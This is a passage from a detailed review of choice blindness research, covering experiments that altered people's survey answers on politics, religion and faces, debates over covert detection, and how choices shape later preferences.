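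The comparison between the groups is the study's strongest evidence, because it shows that voting intentions changed less without false feedback. It does not show which part of the procedure caused the change. People in the manipulated group accepted altered answers, argued for them and then saw a total that favoured the other coalition, while the control group mostly saw a total that matched their own views. A third group that saw a false total but kept its real answers would separate the effect of the total from that of the arguments.

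Individuals also varied a lot around the averages. The standard deviation in the manipulated group was 24.7 mm, well above the mean, so some people must have moved a long way while others hardly moved or went in the opposite direction.

### The figure of 48 per cent

Hall and colleagues' best-known result is that 48% of the manipulated group were willing to consider switching coalitions, when polls at the time classed about 10% of voters as undecided. The 48% combines four groups:

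- 10% switched from firmly supporting one coalition to firmly supporting the other, moving 71 mm on average.
- 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided.
- 6% went from being undecided to supporting a coalition.
- 12% were undecided both before and after.

The rounded figures add up to 47%. The third group and the last group, together 18% of the manipulated participants, were undecided before anyone altered their answers, so the sample was already more open than the polls suggested. The last group did not change on this classification. The other 29% began with a coalition and left it, but only about a third of them switched to the other side.

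In his thesis, Strandberg instead reports that 45% of participants shifted their voting intention toward the false feedback. This figure seems to exclude the 12% who stayed undecided and include another 10% who moved at least 20 mm without changing category. It better describes how many people moved, but it combines small movements with complete changes of side.

The margin of error, ±9.2 percentage points, covers only the chance variation expected in a sample of 113. It doesn't account for how the researchers found their participants, who were volunteers in two cities in southern Sweden with an average age of about 30. The researchers also give the breakdown only for the manipulated group, so we don't know how many people in the control group changed category. Participants learned about the trick straight after the experiment, and some were relieved. One exclaimed, "pheeew… I'm not a social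 democrat after all!" Nobody checked how they went on to vote.

### Two attempts in Argentina

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) repeated the Swedish study before the second round of Argentina's 2015 presidential election, between Daniel Scioli of the governing party and Mauricio Macri of the opposition. Argentine parties do not divide neatly into left and right, so the researchers chose 12 statements that separated supporters of the outgoing president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, from her critics.

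In the first experiment, three trained magicians approached people in Buenos Aires and switched their paper questionnaires. The 56 participants explained 131 altered answers and detected 53 of them (40%). Of the 56, 48 accepted at least one altered answer. As in Sweden, the experimenter used a transparent sheet to show that the participant's answers favoured the other side. But nobody who had supported either candidate changed their voting intention.

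The sample is small, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If each of 56 people had a 10% chance of switching sides, as in Sweden, the probability that none would switch is 0.9⁵⁶, or about 0.3%. Some participants may have had no candidate at the start, which would make the result a little less surprising.

The second experiment ran on a website, and 3,106 people finished it. After they answered the 12 questions, the site showed them four of their answers again. For 2,472 people, the researchers had altered two of the four. Any answer on the "agree" side became 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and any answer on the "disagree" side became 60, so the altered answer was always mild and just across the midpoint. Participants rated their confidence in each answer and said whether they wanted to change it, which the researchers used to measure detection.

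Participants requested changes to 45% of the altered answers and about 7% of the unaltered ones, so some of the apparent detections must have been second thoughts or slips. The paper's percentages for individual participants add up to 110%, with 74% said to have caught at least one alteration and 36% neither. Elsewhere the researchers count 816 people who caught neither, about a third of the group.

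Participants then read that a complex algorithm had found their opinions to be closer to those of the candidate they did not intend to vote for. The researchers wrote this message to sound scientific, and it did not depend on their answers. Among people with altered answers, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group. The 95% margin of error on this 1.1-point difference is roughly 1.7 points either way, so the effect could be two or three points but not ten.

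Even people who accepted an altered answer were less confident in it, averaging 74.2 out of 100, compared with 80.4 for unaltered answers at about the same position on the scale. Rieznik and colleagues call this "unconscious detection of self-deception", but the drop could also come from people who noticed something and kept quiet.

### Clinton, Trump and "open-minded" voters

Both election studies moved people's answers across the midpoint, whereas Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, moved them towards it. They asked people to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as trustworthiness and experience, by marking a line with one candidate's picture at each end. The false feedback made partisans look moderate, but it did not reverse attitudes in the strict sense, since nobody ended up with the opposite opinion.

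For the first experiment, the researchers recruited people in New York during the week of the first presidential debate of 2016, and analysed data from 122 of them. They used the glued strip on 69 people and kept the other 53 as a control group. They moved an average of 8.5 answers per person closer to the middle, and asked participants about three of these. Participants corrected only 12%. One man had marked Clinton as far more experienced, at 94% on her side of the scale. When he saw his mark at 59%, he explained that both candidates had experience in their own fields.

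The experimenter then counted how many marks fell in the middle 30% of the line, which the overlay labelled "open-minded". Participants had originally placed an average of 4.3 of their 12 marks there, and the alterations raised this to 7.9. When the experimenter asked why most of their answers were open-minded, 94% of the manipulated group offered a justification. One said, "I'd like to think I'm a little moderate."

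Most of these participants were young Clinton supporters, so the researchers ran a second experiment online with 498 Americans a few days before the election. For 405 of them, the researchers moved five answers into the middle of the scale. They then told participants that the order of questions can influence answers and asked them to check theirs. The 405 corrected 41% of the alterations, far more than participants in New York had. Clinton supporters corrected an average of 2.32 of the five and Trump supporters 2.36. Of those who then saw their summary, 71% of Clinton supporters and 73% of Trump supporters justified their apparent open-mindedness.

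Neither experiment changed people's overall opinion of the candidates. In New York, participants rated each candidate's competence as a leader, and the gap between the two ratings was 53 points in the manipulated group and 48 in the control group, a difference well within chance. Online, participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (favouring Trump) to 100 (favouring Clinton). The manipulated group averaged 64 and the control group 69, which was also not a reliable difference. However, the online comparison could miss an effect if the feedback made everyone more moderate, because Clinton supporters would move down the scale and Trump supporters would move up, partly cancelling out in the average.

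Participants' justifications of the summary also need to be treated with some caution. "Open-minded" is a compliment, which people may accept more readily than a correct description. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that participants might have reacted differently to "wishy-washy" or even "moderate". Two judges decided whether each explanation counted as a justification. They agreed in 75% of cases in New York and only 62% online, where most explanations were a phrase or a sentence.

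### Religious belief

*I once was blind* (McKay, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which researchers reversed people's answers to questions about religion, such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good in the world. A substantial share of participants endorsed and justified the reversed answers. Religious people were no less likely than atheists to detect the alterations.

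The manipulation also strongly shifted the religious attitudes that people expressed afterwards towards the false answers. The researchers report an effect of d > 1, meaning that the shift was larger than one standard deviation. The published averages and standard deviations from the Swedish election study give an effect of about d = 0.66. The two are not directly comparable, because McKay and colleagues altered religious answers and then measured religious attitudes, whereas the Swedish researchers altered answers on policy and then measured voting intentions. In a closer match, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments that altered people's answers on political issues and then asked them about the same issues again. Those who had accepted false answers shifted towards them, and part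 of the shift remained a week later.

### Who corrects a reversal

The best predictor of whether people correct a reversed answer is how strongly they answered that question. In the moral survey, people with more extreme ratings were more likely to detect the reversal, and the relationship was stronger for current issues (r = 0.45) than for principles (r = 0.25). In the Argentine web experiment, people detected about 25% of the alterations to weak opinions, and the rate was more than 40 percentage points higher for the strongest opinions.

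However, the experimenters also moved strong answers further, so the size of the change may explain why people noticed these reversals more often, rather than strong answers being easier to recognise. Reversing a 9 on the moral survey shifts it by eight points, while reversing a 6 shifts it by two. The Argentine web experiment had the same problem because it moved every "agree" answer to 40, wherever it had started. Hall and colleagues acknowledged the problem in the moral survey and suggested moving all ratings by the same distance, for example from 9 to 4 and from 8 to 3. In the 2010 election study, the alterations that people corrected were no larger than those they accepted, which is some evidence against distance as the explanation.

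How people describe themselves is much less informative about whether they will catch a reversal. In the moral survey, people who said they had strong moral opinions caught no more reversals than others. The same was true in the Swedish election study of people who called themselves politically engaged or certain of their views. Political activity made some difference in the moral survey, where politically active people caught more reversals on current issues than on abstract principles.

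Strandberg, Hall and colleagues looked for better predictors in a 2019 experiment with 118 people. Participants responded to short, divisive statements, including one that Sweden should abolish its monarchy. A computer program then moved some answers to random positions on the other side of the scale, so a 99 could become a 1. Participants corrected 58.4% of the alterations. The researchers had also asked participants how important each issue was to them, how certain they felt about it, how interested they were in politics, how much they enjoyed thinking hard and how much they valued consistency. None of these measures improved on the strength of the answer as a predictor. Strandberg points out that people may judge their certainty from how strongly they have just answered, in which case asking about it adds little.

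In the second of the 2018 experiments, participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. People who scored higher corrected more of the altered answers, perhaps because they had firmer opinions or better remembered where they had put their marks.

Party and sex have had little effect on how often people notice that their answers were altered. In the Argentine web experiment, supporters of the government caught 48% of alterations and supporters of the opposition 40%, while women caught 47% and men 43%. These differences are statistically reliable because there were thousands of participants, but each factor explained less than half a per cent of the variation. Strandberg's thesis cites the same study as evidence that supporters of the rival parties did not differ, but that is true only of the study's smaller street experiment.

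The subject of the question mattered more. Government supporters were better at catching altered answers about welfare and the distribution of wealth, and opposition supporters were better at catching those about government corruption. These issues were central to each side's case. A person may therefore have a few political opinions that are very hard to switch and many that are not, and an overall detection rate averages the two kinds together.

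### Why voting intentions moved only in Sweden

In the table, the figure for the moral survey includes retrospective detections, and the figure for the Argentine web survey includes people who would have changed their answer anyway.

| Survey | What the researchers did to the answers | Altered answers corrected | Effect on a broader judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral survey, Sweden | Reversed the statement | 47% | Not measured |
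| Election survey, Sweden | Moved answers to the other side | 22% | Voting intention moved 15.9 mm, against 1.7 mm in the control group |
| Street survey, Argentina | Moved answers to the other side | 40% | Nobody changed candidate |
| Web survey, Argentina | Moved answers just past the midpoint | 45% | 5% changed their vote, against 3.9% in the control group |
| Paper survey, United States | Moved answers towards the middle | 12% | No reliable change in rated competence |
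| Online survey, United States | Moved answers into the middle | 41% | No reliable change in overall preference |

Part of the contrast between Sweden and Argentina may come from the way the researchers measured voting intentions. The Swedes marked a line, on which a movement of 16 mm is easy to see. The Argentines named a candidate, and a Scioli voter who had become a little less sure of him would still have named Scioli. The Swedish figure most comparable to the Argentine result is the 10% who switched from one coalition to the other. The difference is then smaller but still real, since nobody in the Argentine street survey switched.

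The size of the alterations cannot explain the difference in their effect on votes. The web survey used mild alterations, but the street survey used reversals like the Swedish ones and had no more effect. People may, however, correct larger alterations more often. The American paper survey had some of the gentlest alterations and the fewest corrections, while the 2019 experiment had some of the most extreme alterations and the most corrections. The Argentine web survey does not fit this pattern, because people objected to nearly half of its mild alterations.

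A summary score might persuade people by giving them a reason to reconsider their vote, but only if they believe it measures what their vote depends on. The Swedish statements came from the coalitions' own platforms, and participants helped to add up the total. Participants in the Argentine street survey also saw their answers counted, but several dismissed the result, saying the questions had missed what they really cared about. Online participants there could not see how the supposed algorithm worked. The American score gave people even less reason to change their minds about the candidates, because a voter with seven "open-minded" answers and five for Clinton still favours Clinton and can accept the score without reconsidering their vote.

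People in Argentina also corrected 40% of the altered answers, compared with 22% in Sweden. Each correction makes the false total less lopsided, and in Sweden less lopsided totals were associated with smaller changes in voting intention. The higher correction rate probably accounts for some of the difference between the two countries' results.

Talking to an experimenter face to face could make people less willing to object. In the two American surveys, people corrected 12% of alterations in person and 41% online, but other differences between the surveys could also explain this gap. The online participants had instructions to check their answers, saw more of the alterations and were closer to election day. They could also blame a software error, which is a less plausible explanation for a changed answer on paper. In Argentina, where the researchers ran both kinds of survey before the same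 vote, people corrected 40% of alterations in person and 45% online, and the gap disappears if one subtracts the 7% of unaltered answers that online participants also wanted to change.

In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in three experiments that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. A participant who trusts the researcher has less reason to suspect the form. Strandberg and colleagues also wondered whether explaining an altered answer aloud commits people to it and so reduces corrections. But in the 2018 experiments, people who had to explain their answers corrected more of the alterations (54.5%) than people who only had to read them out (44.6%).

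The remaining explanation is party identity. A voter can accept a set of reversed policy opinions and still vote as before because they think of themselves as a Peronist or a Social Democrat. About half of the Swedes who kept their voting intention said they had relied on their ideological identity or their past votes. In Argentina, people described a strong emotional resistance to voting for the other party. Researchers who use the method argue in Scientific American that political views are quite flexible without the things that normally make people defensive. The Swedish survey came close to removing these, because its statements did not name the parties.

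Identity may well have kept the Argentine voters from changing their minds, but the evidence is largely the reasons people gave afterwards, and the same people had just given fluent reasons for opinions they did not hold. Hall and colleagues admit that they cannot tell whether Swedish voters who dismissed the score as irrelevant were rationalising. No one measured the strength of party identity in the same way in both countries. To test the explanation, researchers could measure it before the survey and then see whether, among people who accept equally lopsided scores, those with weaker party ties change their minds more.

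## Do people fail to notice, or notice and say nothing?

A detection rate counts reports, and a report takes two steps. A person has to notice the switch and then has to mention it, so

P(report) = P(notice) × P(report | notice).

In the 2005 experiment, people reported 13% of the face switches as they happened. The rate would be the same if they noticed 13% of the switches and reported all of them, or if they noticed 65% and reported one in five (0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13). We can't tell from this figure whether people missed most of the switches or noticed most of them and usually kept quiet.

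People also sometimes report a switch that never happened. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, uses these false alarms to separate how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to speak. If H is the proportion of switches a person reports and F the proportion of ordinary trials they wrongly report, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who merely becomes readier to complain raises both H and F and leaves d′ about where it was, while someone who becomes more observant raises d′. But a low d′ does not prove that a person was unaware of the switches, because it depends on what they chose to report.

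### Why someone might accept a switched face

A participant could accept the switched photo for at least five reasons. They may never notice the switch, because they took in too little of the face they chose or have forgotten it. Their brain may register a mismatch without their becoming aware of it. They may notice the switch and stay silent, perhaps because they don't want to accuse the experimenter. They may see that it is the other face and not mind, because they liked both well enough. Or they may trust the card they were handed over their own memory. A man who remembers choosing the other woman, but has just watched the experimenter slide this card across the table, has fairly good evidence that his memory is wrong.

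These explanations make different predictions, though they overlap.

| What happens in an accepted trial | Pupils | Confidence in the original choice | Later memory of the switch | Reaction at debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registration | As on ordinary trials | Often low, if the first look was hasty | None | Surprise |
| Registration without awareness | Wider | No clear prediction | None | Surprise |
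| Awareness with silence | Wider | Can be high | Good | Admits it, or hides it |
| Indifference | Perhaps slightly wider | Low | Good, if they noticed | Little concern |
| Trust in the record | Wider | Lower on average, since doubt makes trust easier | Remembers a mismatch, as their own mistake | Surprise that it was a trick |

Pupils widen with surprise whether or not a person says anything, which makes them useful for studying detection that people don't report. "Covert detection" can mean that a person registers the change and is aware of it, or registers it without awareness, and much of the disagreement is over which of these pupil dilation shows.

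### Two experiments in Tübingen

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) designed two experiments to detect people who notice and say nothing. In the first, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs for three seconds each and pressed a key for the one they thought had scored higher in a photography contest. After 16 of the pairs, they rated the beauty of the picture and their confidence in the choice. They then looked at a cross for two and a half seconds and saw a single picture for five seconds. On eight of these trials, it was the picture they had rejected. They explained their choice aloud only after the five seconds had passed, so that an eye tracker could record their pupils before they spoke.

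The second experiment was closer to the original. It used greyscale photographs of women with neutral expressions, and 23 people chose the more attractive face in each pair. There were again 30 pairs and eight switches.

At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything special, then explained the switches and gave them a questionnaire. They also gave them a sheet showing all 30 pairs in a new order and asked which had been switched.

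| | Colour photographs | Greyscale faces |
|---|---|---|
| Switches in total | 328 | 184 |
| Reported at the time | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Picked out on the sheet afterwards | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| Neither reported nor picked out | 7.0% | 26.1% |
| Unreported switches picked out afterwards | 115 of 138 (83%) | 20 of 68 (29%) |

With the colour photographs, many people seem to have noticed switches without reporting them, starting with the first one. Only 10 of the 41 people reported the first switch, but 31 identified it later. Ten people reported none of the eight switches, but later identified an average of 6.7 of them.

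Participants' own accounts also suggest that some people noticed switches without reporting them at the time. Before anyone had explained the switches, 30 of the 41 mentioned them when asked if anything had been special about the experiment. At the same stage of the 2005 interviews, there was one retrospective detection among 118 people. Of the ten who had stayed silent throughout, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Of the 13 who explained why they had reported some switches but not others, 11 had thought they pressed the wrong key. At the sixth switch, one participant said they were "pretty sure" they had selected the other picture, and added that on earlier trials they had wondered whether the mistake was their own.

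Eight of the ten silent participants also said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them, which is bluffing rather than confabulation.

Pupils widened more on manipulated trials than on ordinary ones, by 0.58 standard deviations with the photographs and 0.56 with the faces. The increase did not depend reliably on whether people spoke up. With the photographs, it was 0.65 for switches that people reported and 0.53 for those they only picked out afterwards. With the faces, it was 0.52 for reported switches and 0.85 for those picked out afterwards. The researchers could tell manipulated trials from ordinary ones 61 to 66% of the time using pupil size alone, but they could not tell reported switches from unreported ones better than chance.

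The researchers expected people to report more switches when the two pictures differed more in quality and when money was at stake. In the first experiment, they told 21 participants that each correct choice would improve their chances in a raffle for 50-euro vouchers. This had no reliable effect on reporting, but the estimate was so imprecise that a large effect remains possible. Both groups also described themselves as highly motivated, and the raffle rewarded good guesses about the contest, not getting the right picture back. The difference between the pictures' contest ratings had no reliable effect either, but with the faces, people reported fewer switches when the two women were similarly attractive.

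In both experiments, people reported a switch more often when they had felt confident about the choice, and reports became more common as the switches accumulated. Grassi and colleagues suggest that some participants who were unsure or indifferent had changed their minds. One participant described a choice as "a 50:50 decision" while giving reasons for the picture they had not chosen, and later identified that switch on the sheet.

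### How far the evidence goes

Grassi and colleagues call their evidence for covert detection "conclusive". The evidence does show conclusively that some people in experiments like these notice a switch and don't mention it, since participants described doing so, many of them before they had heard about the trick. It is much weaker on how often this happens, and weaker still on whether it happened in the 2005 study.

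The researchers estimate that 65.5% of the unreported switches (135 of 206) were covert detections. This figure combines rates of 83% for the photographs and 29% for the faces, and the photographs supplied two thirds of the trials. It also depends on the memory sheet, which is an imperfect test in two ways.

First, people forget switches that they did notice. In the face experiment, they picked out only 52.7% of the switches they had themselves reported aloud, so 29% is probably too low. They also wrongly picked out 8.7% of the other pairs. If they remembered silent detections as well as spoken ones, and picked out truly missed switches only as often as ordinary pairs, the proportion c of unreported switches that they had noticed satisfies

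0.294 = 0.527c + 0.087(1 − c),

which gives c ≈ 0.47. The same calculation for the photographs gives about 0.96. On this reckoning, people had noticed nearly all the unreported switches of photographs and about half the unreported switches of faces.

Second, a person may work out only at the end that a switch took place, when they see a pair on the sheet and remember that they chose one picture but talked about the other. People can keep the memory this would require. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate 20 women's faces for sympathy on a 10-point scale, then showed them three of their ratings, each altered by three points. People missed nearly 41% of the errors. But when they later learned that some ratings had been false and tried to recall the originals, they gave the false rating in only 3%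 of trials, and they remembered the original no better when they had detected the error. Some of them may also have noticed errors and said nothing. Still, a good memory for the original answer doesn't show that a person compared it with the false one at the time. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that inference after the fact could have inflated their results.

The pupil measurements leave the question open, even though the eye tracker recorded them before any explanation or debriefing. The researchers predicted that if people had truly missed the switches they neither reported nor picked out later, their pupils would behave as on ordinary trials. In the first experiment, pupils widened on these trials by a statistically unreliable 0.25 standard deviations, but there were only 16 such trials, from 11 people. In the second, they widened by 0.53 standard deviations, about as much as when people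 reported the switch. Either people had noticed these switches too and then failed to identify them on the sheet, or pupils can widen without the person knowing that anything is wrong. The second possibility would make pupil size a poor test of awareness.

Pupils may widen on manipulated trials even if the brain hasn't registered a switch, because people are looking at the picture they rejected. On ordinary trials they see the one they chose, which they probably like better and may have looked at for longer. The researchers matched the pictures for brightness and found only a small difference in contrast, but nobody ran the easy control of openly showing participants a rejected picture and measuring their pupils.

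The Tübingen task also differs from the card trick in ways that could make people more likely to notice a switch and say nothing. Participants could blame a switch on a mistaken key press or a computer fault, but someone who has pointed at a photograph has neither explanation. They had five seconds to study the picture before they had to speak, and the task included eight switches instead of three, which gave them more chances to become suspicious. In the first experiment, they were guessing what other people had liked, so they had less of their own taste to defend. If people had noticed 29% of the unreported switches in the 2005 study, they would have noticed about 38% of all the switches (0.13 + 0.87 × 0.29). At 65.5%, they would have noticed 70%. This range is too wide to be much help, and there is no good reason to think that either the 29% or the 65.5% applies to the card trick.

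Grassi and colleagues accept that people facing a magic trick would have different reasons for staying silent than people using a computer, but they see no reason why only computer users would notice a switch without reporting it. This seems right, and a skilful trick might even make people more likely to doubt their own memory, since they would otherwise have to doubt what they had just seen.

### The Lund group's case for real failures

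The Lund researchers argued against covert detection in earlier work. To make objecting easy in the moral survey, Hall and colleagues told participants that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions. Correcting a form is also familiar, because everyone occasionally misreads a question or ticks the wrong box. Finally, the debriefing questions gave anyone embarrassed about defending the wrong opinion a chance to claim that they had suspected something.

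Hall and colleagues also report that people who had not detected a change were surprised and curious when they learned of it, in sharp contrast to those who had. They think it very unlikely that so many people noticed the change, hid that they had, and then faked surprise.

This is a good argument against the idea that people see through the trick and play along, but a weak one against the idea that they notice a mismatch and assume the record is right. A participant who thinks they marked the wrong end of the scale will still be surprised to hear that somebody glued a slip of paper over the page. The same problem affects the finding that 84% of those who had missed every switched face said they would notice such a switch. The Lund group takes this as a sign that they had noticed nothing. But someone who had noticed and blamed themselves would probably also say yes, although the question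 gave them an obvious chance to mention it.

An earlier study from Lund used pupil size to argue the opposite of the Tübingen study. Pärnamets's doctoral thesis, *Observing and influencing preferences in real time* (2015), describes an experiment in which 76 people chose between faces on a screen and then indicated which feature had mattered most. One of the options was that they preferred the other face. There were eight switches per person, and participants detected 59% of them. When they detected a switch, their pupils were wider, they answered faster, and they looked less at the face and more at the options than when they did not. Pärnamets argues that these differences should not exist if people noticed every switch and merely kept quiet about some.

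The result counts against the view that all accepted trials are covert detections, but it doesn't rule out that many are. The average for accepted trials may combine trials in which people were fully surprised with trials in which they noticed nothing. Preparing to reject the face could also widen the pupils. In a 2023 manuscript that Grassi and colleagues discuss, Pärnamets and colleagues report that pupils were also wider on accepted manipulated trials than on ordinary ones. Pärnamets and colleagues attribute this to mental effort without awareness, while Grassi and colleagues think it reflects silent noticing. The 2023 study had no memory test, so its results cannot show which explanation is right. Argentine voters' lower confidence in altered answers they had accepted could likewise have arisen with or without awareness.

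The most direct way to remove the incentive for silence is to ask people to look for switches, and the Lund group had expected most people to spot them when asked. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* (2022), a conference abstract by members of the same group, reports an online experiment in which people still accepted outcomes they had not chosen, despite being told to detect false ones. Politeness can hardly explain that, so at least some failures to notice must be real. However, the abstract gives no detection rates, and some participants may have noticed a mismatch and decided that their own memory was at fault. The researchers propose a similar explanation, in which people weigh signs of a mismatch against their belief that the feedback is reliable, and choice blindness occurs when the belief outweighs the signs.

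### Trust in the experimenter

Marchant and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by varying how much participants could trust the experimenter. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a screen and then clicked on a reason, such as "eyes" or "mouth", or on "I chose the other card". The program switched the 7th, 10th and 14th choices. Between the 8th and 9th trials, some students saw a fake Windows error message and went to get help. A professional actor then fixed the problem, either confidently or while admitting that he wasn't really up to it.

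Before the error message, each group reported between 11% and 15% of the switches. At the next switch, students who had met the incompetent helper reported 44%, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last switch, the difference was no longer reliable.

The effect also appeared when the information came earlier and from someone else. In the second experiment, the actor posed as another participant in the waiting room and either praised the laboratory or said it was unreliable. Five of the 20 students who heard the criticism reported the first switch, compared with none of the 21 who heard the praise. In the third experiment, 442 people online read a welcome message that made the research team seem either more or less experienced. The groups again differed at the first switch, but the difference was small, only just passed a one-sided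 test, and faded over the later trials.

These participants may have looked more carefully because they expected mistakes, or they may have needed less evidence before they complained. False alarms favour the second explanation. In the waiting-room experiment, students who had heard bad things reported 20% of the switches (12 of 60) and 2.9% of the ordinary trials (d′ ≈ 1.05). The others reported 7.9% of the switches (5 of 63) and 0.4% of the ordinary trials (d′ ≈ 1.24). So distrust more than doubled the number of reports without making people any better at telling switches from ordinary trials. The d′ values are rough because there were only seven false alarms in the first group and one in the second. False alarms also rose in the online experiment but not in the first one.

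Marchant and colleagues describe the effect of distrust as a lower threshold for reporting a switch. In their account, a switch produces a noisy error signal, and people report it only if it is strong enough. Distrust could lower the threshold by making an error seem more likely or by making it less awkward to point out, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. A signal below the threshold might be a conscious doubt that the person dismisses, or it might never reach awareness. The experiments don't settle this either.

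If awkwardness were the main obstacle, people who feel less social pressure should report more switches. Remington and colleagues (2024), in *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people*, tested this with autistic adults, because earlier research had found that autistic people conform less to others' opinions. Participants chose one face from each of 25 pairs on a laptop and justified each choice by ticking boxes, one of which read "I did not intend to choose this face". The program switched five of the choices. Neither the autistic nor the non-autistic group detected more than two of the switches on average, and the groups did not differ significantly.

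According to the abstract, social demands do not influence choice blindness. The conclusion in the discussion is only that they are not the sole cause, which is about as much as the experiment can support. The sample was small, with 18 autistic and 32 non-autistic participants listed in the methods section. The abstract gives 16 and 21, but the published statistics fit the larger numbers. There were also so few detections in either group that a difference would have been hard to find. And ticking a box on a laptop involves hardly any social pressure, so being able to resist such pressure would make little difference to a person's answers. Comparing the two groups face to face, with a card trick, would be more informative.

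Other attempts to link silence to personality have found little. Marchant and colleagues report that measures of compliance and of the desire to make a good impression have consistently failed to explain who detects a switch, while Grassi and colleagues call the results mixed. Grassi and colleagues also describe a 2016 study by Somerville and McGowan in which children chose between familiar brands of chocolate and detected about 85% of the switches. Children are not usually thought of as bold in correcting adult researchers, so any reluctance they felt must have been weaker than their desire for the chocolate they had chosen. The brands were probably also much easier to tell apart than two strangers' faces.

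Trust explains more of this evidence than politeness does. It accounts for the effect of an incompetent experimenter, for the people in Tübingen who blamed their own fingers, and for the rise in reports as errors accumulate. It can also affect people when they are alone.

### What survives if much detection is covert

The proportion of switched answers that people accept is an upper limit on how often they fail to recognise that an answer is not theirs. In the Tübingen face experiment, people let about 40% of the switches pass, but they may have noticed half of those. The 87% of switched faces that people accepted in 2005 must also include some that they noticed, and nobody knows how many. This uncertainty most weakens claims about how little people know of their own choices, because those claims depend on people really failing to notice.

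The finding that people leave a false record uncorrected holds whether they miss the error or notice it and say nothing. Either way, a pollster who reads an answer back and hears no objection has learned very little.

If some people notice the switch and say nothing, the explanations given for switched choices are harder to interpret. Someone who knowingly bluffs with ease gives us no reason to suspect that people unknowingly invent the reasons for their real choices. The evidence for confabulation is stronger when people seem to have believed the false answer, like the Swede who was relieved to learn that he was not a social democrat after all.

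Comparisons with a control group are more reliable. Swedish voters who received false answers changed their voting intentions much more than those who received their own, however many of them had private doubts. Someone who is only humouring the experimenter might keep pretending for one more question, but has no reason to hold the new opinion a week later, as some participants in the 2018 experiments did.

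People who notice the switch and say nothing may be indifferent or trusting, and the difference matters a good deal for the stability of preferences. Someone who doesn't mind getting the wrong face has only a weak preference between the two. Someone who trusts the card may have a strong preference but a mistaken belief about which face they chose. An experimenter could distinguish them by revealing the switch and offering the choice again. The person who trusted the card should go back to the original face, while the person who didn't mind might take either.

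## How accepting a false choice changes later preferences

Long before the first choice blindness experiments, psychologists claimed that choosing between things changes how much people like them. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked people to rate a set of items, choose between two of them, and rate the whole set again. The second time, people tended to rate the item they had picked higher than before and the one they had turned down lower. Psychologists call this widening gap the spreading of alternatives, and Brehm's procedure the free-choice paradigm. Later researchers reported the same effect in young children, patients with amnesia and capuchin monkeys.

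Psychologists have commonly explained the spread as a way of reducing cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding thoughts that don't fit together (Lee and Holyoak, 2023). Someone who turns down an item they liked about as much as the one they took can ease the discomfort by deciding that the rejected item was never that good. If choosing does change liking in this way, a choice partly creates the preference that an observer infers from it.

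### How noise can imitate a change of mind

Chen and Risen's *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) objected that the spread can appear even if nobody's liking changes, because ratings are imprecise and a choice gives a clue to which were too high and which too low.

Suppose a man's rating of a painting is always one point above or below his real liking for it, and he gives two paintings a 5. His real liking for each is either 4 or 6, and we can assume the four combinations are equally likely. He then picks the painting he prefers, or tosses a coin if he likes both equally.

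| Real liking for the two paintings | Painting he chooses | Painting he rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 and 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 and 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 |

If he rates many such pairs again, his errors cancel out, and the second ratings average 5.5 for the chosen paintings and 4.5 for the rejected ones. The gap between the chosen and rejected paintings has grown by one point, although he likes every painting exactly as much as before.

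The same thing happens if he rates the paintings twice and only then chooses. Chen and Risen ran this version alongside the usual one, and the ratings spread apart in both, as Johansson and colleagues recount in their 2014 paper on preference change. When the choice came last, it could not have affected the ratings. The artefact also makes the results with children and monkeys less impressive, since it can arise in any subject whose answers are noisy.

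Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), found that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was incorrect as stated, although they recovered the result in a particular case. So noise doesn't have to produce a spread in every free-choice experiment. But the paintings show that it can, so a spread alone is poor evidence that choosing changes liking.

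### Choices that carry no information

If a coin had made all the man's choices, the chosen and rejected paintings would both average 5, with no spread between them. Researchers can therefore avoid the artefact by arranging choices that don't depend on what a person likes. Sharot and two colleagues (2010) did this with holiday destinations. Participants rated a list of destinations and then chose between pairs they had rated equally. The researchers told them that each pair flashed up too briefly to see, but the screen showed only nonsense symbols. Participants then saw which destination they had "chosen" and later rated it more highly, but they did not lower their rating of the other one. In a follow-up, some of these changes were still present up to three years later.

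Critics have asked whether a guess between invisible options is a choice at all. The effects are also small. Johansson and colleagues cite an average of d = 0.26, about a quarter of a standard deviation, across four studies that avoided the artefact. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman later meta-analysed only artefact-free versions of the paradigm and concluded that choices change preferences as well as reflecting them (*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, 2021).

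Some tests have found little or no effect of choice on later preferences. Holden (2009), in *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, found no change when people had initially liked one item more than the other, and at most weak evidence of change when they had liked both equally. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered experiment on risky decisions with real incentives, which found no support for the effect. Choosing probably does change liking a little, most plausibly when people like the options about equally, but the effect may not extend to choices between gambles.

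### Believing you chose something

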